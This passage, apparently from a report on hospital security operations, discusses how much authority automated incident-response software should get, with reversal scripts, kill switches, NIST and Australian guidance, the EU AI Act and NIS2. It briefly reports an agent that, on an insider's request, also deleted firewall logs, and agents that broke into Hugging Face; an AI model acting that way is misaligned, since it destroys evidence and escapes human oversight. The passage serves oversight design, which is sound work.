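*SENTINEL-RL* proposes that the software write a reversal script for every action and attach it to the incident record, so that an analyst can run it with one click. The software should base the script on the state recorded before the action, such as which groups an account belonged to, and the hospital should test it beforehand. A script cannot make up for the hours when wards lacked documents, or reverse a restoration if nobody made a copy first.

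Undoing containment is also risky, because it gives a real intruder their access back. In Zeltser's example, the help desk can release a wrongly isolated machine within minutes. This helps an innocent clerk, but an intruder could phone the help desk and pretend to be her. Staff should call the clerk back on a known number and check with the analyst before releasing the machine. Before unlocking the administrator's account, they should set a new password and end all open sessions.

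### Widening and withdrawing authority

Zeltser's scheme gives software more freedom after a good record and less after mistakes. In its example for isolation, a person approves every isolation at first. Accurate isolations over a full quarter are grounds for letting the software act alone within limits, and two false ones in a quarter are grounds for withdrawing that freedom.

Both thresholds need to be stated with a number of cases, because two false isolations may be an excellent result out of 500 but are alarming out of ten. A quarter with no false isolations also proves little if the software isolated only ten machines. By the same calculation as for testing approvers, the hospital would need 149 correct isolations in a row to be 95% confident that no more than 2% are wrong, the highest rate Slankamenac suggests managers might accept. At ten isolations a quarter, that would take almost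 four years.

For laptops, though, a 2% limit is probably too strict. In the invented example, immediate isolation was worthwhile even if only 3% of alarms were real, so a short and imperfect record may be enough. An action whose mistakes do more harm needs a longer record of its own. The hospital can build one faster by having the software record what it would have done while people decide, and checking those proposals against the outcome of each case.

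A change of model should reopen the decision, because the record is based on the old model's performance. Authority in Zeltser's scheme also expires on a set date, after which a person has to approve each action until the accountable person renews the authority. This stops forgotten permissions from remaining in force, but if the date passes on a Saturday night, laptop isolation will wait for an approver who may not know that approval is now required. The hospital should set the date for a weekday morning and warn the accountable person weeks ahead.

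Only that person should widen the software's authority, but any analyst on duty should be able to suspend it. *SENTINEL-RL* includes a switch that returns the whole system to simple logging in under a minute. This helps if the software starts isolating healthy machines, but during an attack it would also stop the correct isolations. A separate switch for each kind of action would let the analyst stop the software from locking accounts while it continues to isolate infected laptops.

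## What do laws and official guidance require?

The European Union's main laws on AI and network security contain no general rule that a person must approve containment or recovery before it runs. They require organisations to manage risks and report serious incidents quickly, and some AI systems to allow human control. American and Australian guidance recommends prior approval for certain actions, but organisations don't have to follow it unless a contract or another rule requires them to.

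### NIST on automatic containment

In NIST's incident guide, Nelson and colleagues label some items as things an organisation should do and others as things it should consider doing. They put automatic containment, such as quarantining malicious software or moving an infected computer to an isolated network, in the second group. They recommend more firmly that staff be able to choose and carry out containment by hand, either instead of the automatic measures or alongside them. A hospital that lets software isolate laptops without human approval therefore follows the guide, as long as its analysts can also choose and carry out containment themselves.

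The guide treats eradication the same way, and gives disabling breached accounts as one example. For recovery, it says staff should know which authorisations each part of the plan needs, but it doesn't say which parts should need authorisation.

The guide says that everyone with a role in the response should have the authority to carry it out. If the hospital hires an outside company to run its SOC, the contract should state whether that company may switch off a service immediately. Otherwise the company and the hospital may each wait for the other to act. The guide is voluntary for organisations outside government.

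*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary NIST draft, published in December 2025, that includes AI-enabled defence as one of its three subjects. NIST held three working sessions on it in spring 2026 and has since renamed it the *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "super intelligence". NIST's project page of that name lists no final version and says that NIST is reviewing comments. The consultancy KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators might use the profile as a benchmark for diligence even though it is voluntary. That is only a prediction, but voluntary guidance could well matter in a dispute over whether a hospital took reasonable care.

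### Guidance on AI that acts

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) would let AI run several playbooks at once, at machine speed, while people keep oversight of high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, the AI proposes containment and a person reviews the proposal. Software may start recovery, but a person should approve destructive or irreversible changes, such as restoring a system.

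The same document recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop changes its state, so a literal reading would require approval even for that, leaving little containment that could happen at machine speed. The agency probably didn't intend this, but the hospital would have to decide for itself what "state-changing" means.

The table compares the hospital's draft plan with both documents. The entries for the Australian guidance assume that the hospital counts the last three steps as high-impact.

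| Step | NIST's incident guide | Australian guidance on AI in defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | Follow the organisation's evidence procedures | Can run automatically |
| 2. Isolate the laptop | Consider automating | Can run automatically, unless it counts as "state-changing" |
| 3. Disable the administrator's account | Consider automating | A person approves |
| 4. Disconnect the file server | Senior leaders may hold the authority | A person approves |
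| 5. Restore the server | Tell staff which authorisations it needs | A person approves |

The five-minute veto window suggested earlier for the administrator's account would not meet the Australian recommendation, because the account locks if nobody answers. The hospital may still choose the veto window, but it should record its reasons.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies also ask for human approval where "the cost of error is high", for example before system resets or the deletion of critical records.

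Disconnecting a hospital's file server is not a low-risk task. However, the guidance mainly covers agents built on language models, and a fixed playbook that isolates a laptop when a certain alert appears is not one. The hospital could therefore keep the playbook and use an agent only to gather and explain evidence.

One of the guidance's examples shows why the agencies are cautious. In it, an organisation gives an agent broad permissions so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to install an update and also to "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow this. At the hospital, an agent that carried out the same request would destroy evidence of the intrusion.

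The agencies also warn against checking an agent's permissions only when it starts, because an attacker can exploit an old authorization. The hospital's software should therefore recheck permissions as well as approvals.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. It also asked for a way to halt agents and for actions that people can review and, where necessary, reverse. It advised defenders to begin with lower-risk uses and give agents more freedom only as confidence in them grows.

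### Industrial equipment

American, Australian, Canadian, German, Dutch, New Zealand and British agencies jointly published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They advise operators of industrial systems to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for some equipment. The word "limit" leaves room for some automatic control.

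When AI changes the logic that controls a machine, the agencies want points at which a person can intervene. They warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they want the equipment to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. The advice is more about AI in normal operation than incident response, but software that blocks commands to the hospital's ventilation during an attack also affects how the ventilation runs, so the same caution seems appropriate.

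CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the industrial network sends data out without giving the AI lasting access back in. The hospital could then include ventilation records in its integrated view of an incident, but the software that assembles the view could not send commands to the ventilation system. The agencies also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, which would help an investigator tell its actions from an engineer's.

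### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
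- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article does not generally require prior approval, so reviewing an action afterwards might be enough if it can be quickly reversed. Relying on later review would be harder to defend for restoring a server, where a mistake can be permanent.

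Article 14 requires prior confirmation only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The lawmakers could have written a similar rule for cybersecurity, but they did not.

Most security tools probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, in the Act's introductory text, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals are not binding by themselves. A hospital's file server isn't on the list, so software that only plans responses to intrusions is probably not high-risk.

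There are at least three less certain cases:

- **Tools with two purposes.** A water company's software might detect intruders and also shut down pumps when the pressure rises. It would not be "solely" for cybersecurity.
- **Medical devices.** AI that is a safety component of a medical device can be high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Recital 55 discusses critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether its exception would cover a security function inside an infusion pump.
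- **Monitoring staff.** The Act's list also covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A risk score meant only to find stolen accounts is probably not that. If the hospital used the clerk's score to judge her conduct at work, it could turn the tool into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties.

No court has settled these questions, and the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

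### What NIS2 asks of managers

NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of important services, including healthcare. Each member country puts it into national law, so details differ. Suppose the hospital group is in an EU country and large enough to be an "essential entity", the category with the strictest supervision.

Under Article 20, the group's management body must take training, approve the group's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. National law must make it possible to hold managers liable if the organisation breaks its security duties, although countries keep their own liability rules for public institutions. Article 21 lists those duties, which include incident handling, backups, crisis management and keeping track of equipment. The measures must be proportionate to the risk and must prevent incidents or minimise their effect on the service's users.

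NIS2 requires people to approve security measures, but not each action taken under them. Pre-authorisation fits this well, because the board can approve a rule such as "software may isolate any office laptop for up to one hour". The directive does not specify how much detail the board must see. If the board approved a general policy without being told that software could disconnect servers, a regulator might doubt that it had approved or overseen that arrangement.

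Article 23 requires reports on significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people.

| Report | Deadline | What the hospital must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of the significant incident | Whether it suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries may be affected |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact, with technical signs of the attack if available |
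| Final report | One month after the notification | A detailed description, the likely cause and the measures taken |

If the hospital is still handling the incident when the final report is due, it sends a progress report instead, and the final report within a month of finishing that work. Authorities can also ask for updates between reports.

None of these deadlines requires the hospital to contain the attack within 24 or 72 hours. The early warning needs little detail, so the hospital can send one before anyone understands the attack. An integrated incident view helps more with the 72-hour notification, because it lists the affected accounts and machines in one place. But the alerts in Canale's simulation contained only about half of an attack's events, so the hospital should describe its first assessment as provisional. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that AI can draft incident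 updates, as long as responders check them before they go out.

An integrated view might also start the reporting period earlier. Three separate anomalies may not make the hospital aware of a significant incident, but one timeline connecting them probably would once somebody reads it. NIS2 does not define awareness, and no published ruling appears to decide whether an unread machine report counts, such as a timeline that the software finishes at 2:05 and nobody opens until Wednesday. In the Capita case, the SOC isolated the device 58 hours after the first alert. If a similar alert had counted as awareness under NIS2, the early warning would have been due 34 hours before the isolation.

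### Who answers for a wrong action?

If the software disconnected the file server by mistake and a patient's treatment suffered, the hospital would normally be held responsible first, because it owes the patient a duty of care and chose to let the software act. The regulator could ask whether the hospital's security measures were proportionate and whether its board had approved and overseen them. If the inventory still listed the server as storage for letters and rotas, the hospital could not easily blame the AI, since NIS2 makes the hospital responsible for keeping track of its equipment.

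The vendor might also be liable. A new EU directive on product liability covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient could claim compensation from the vendor by proving that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Software that correctly followed the hospital's outdated inventory may not be defective. The directive doesn't cover the hospital's own lost working time, so compensation for that would depend on its contract with the vendor. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

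If an analyst had approved the disconnection, her name would be in the log, but she would not necessarily be personally liable. Employers are commonly liable to outsiders for mistakes their staff make at work, though the rules differ between countries. Her approval could still help the hospital show that it took care if she had the time and information to judge the request, but it would be weak evidence if the hospital had given her only ten seconds and a single button.

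### Who answers for a delay?

If the software asked for approval but nobody responded for three hours and the intruder encrypted the server, the hospital would again be the first to be held responsible. It could not defend itself merely by saying that its procedure required approval, because it also chose how many people were on call and what would happen if nobody responded.

Capita's fine is the closest precedent, and it shows that a regulator can punish an organisation for acting too late. However, the regulator applied data protection law, and no approval step had caused the delay. A published penalty for a wrongful automatic containment is harder to find, and no court or regulator appears to have compared the harm from late action with the harm from wrongful containment in one case.

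The lack of published penalties for wrongful containment is weak evidence that automatic action is legally safer, because organisations can often avoid disclosing these mistakes. Wrongly disconnecting a hospital server could harm patients, and a court would then ask why the hospital had allowed the disconnection.

In either case, the hospital's best defence would be records made before the incident. They should show why the board let software isolate laptops, why acting on the file server needed two people's approval, and how the hospital had tested whether those people would answer at night.
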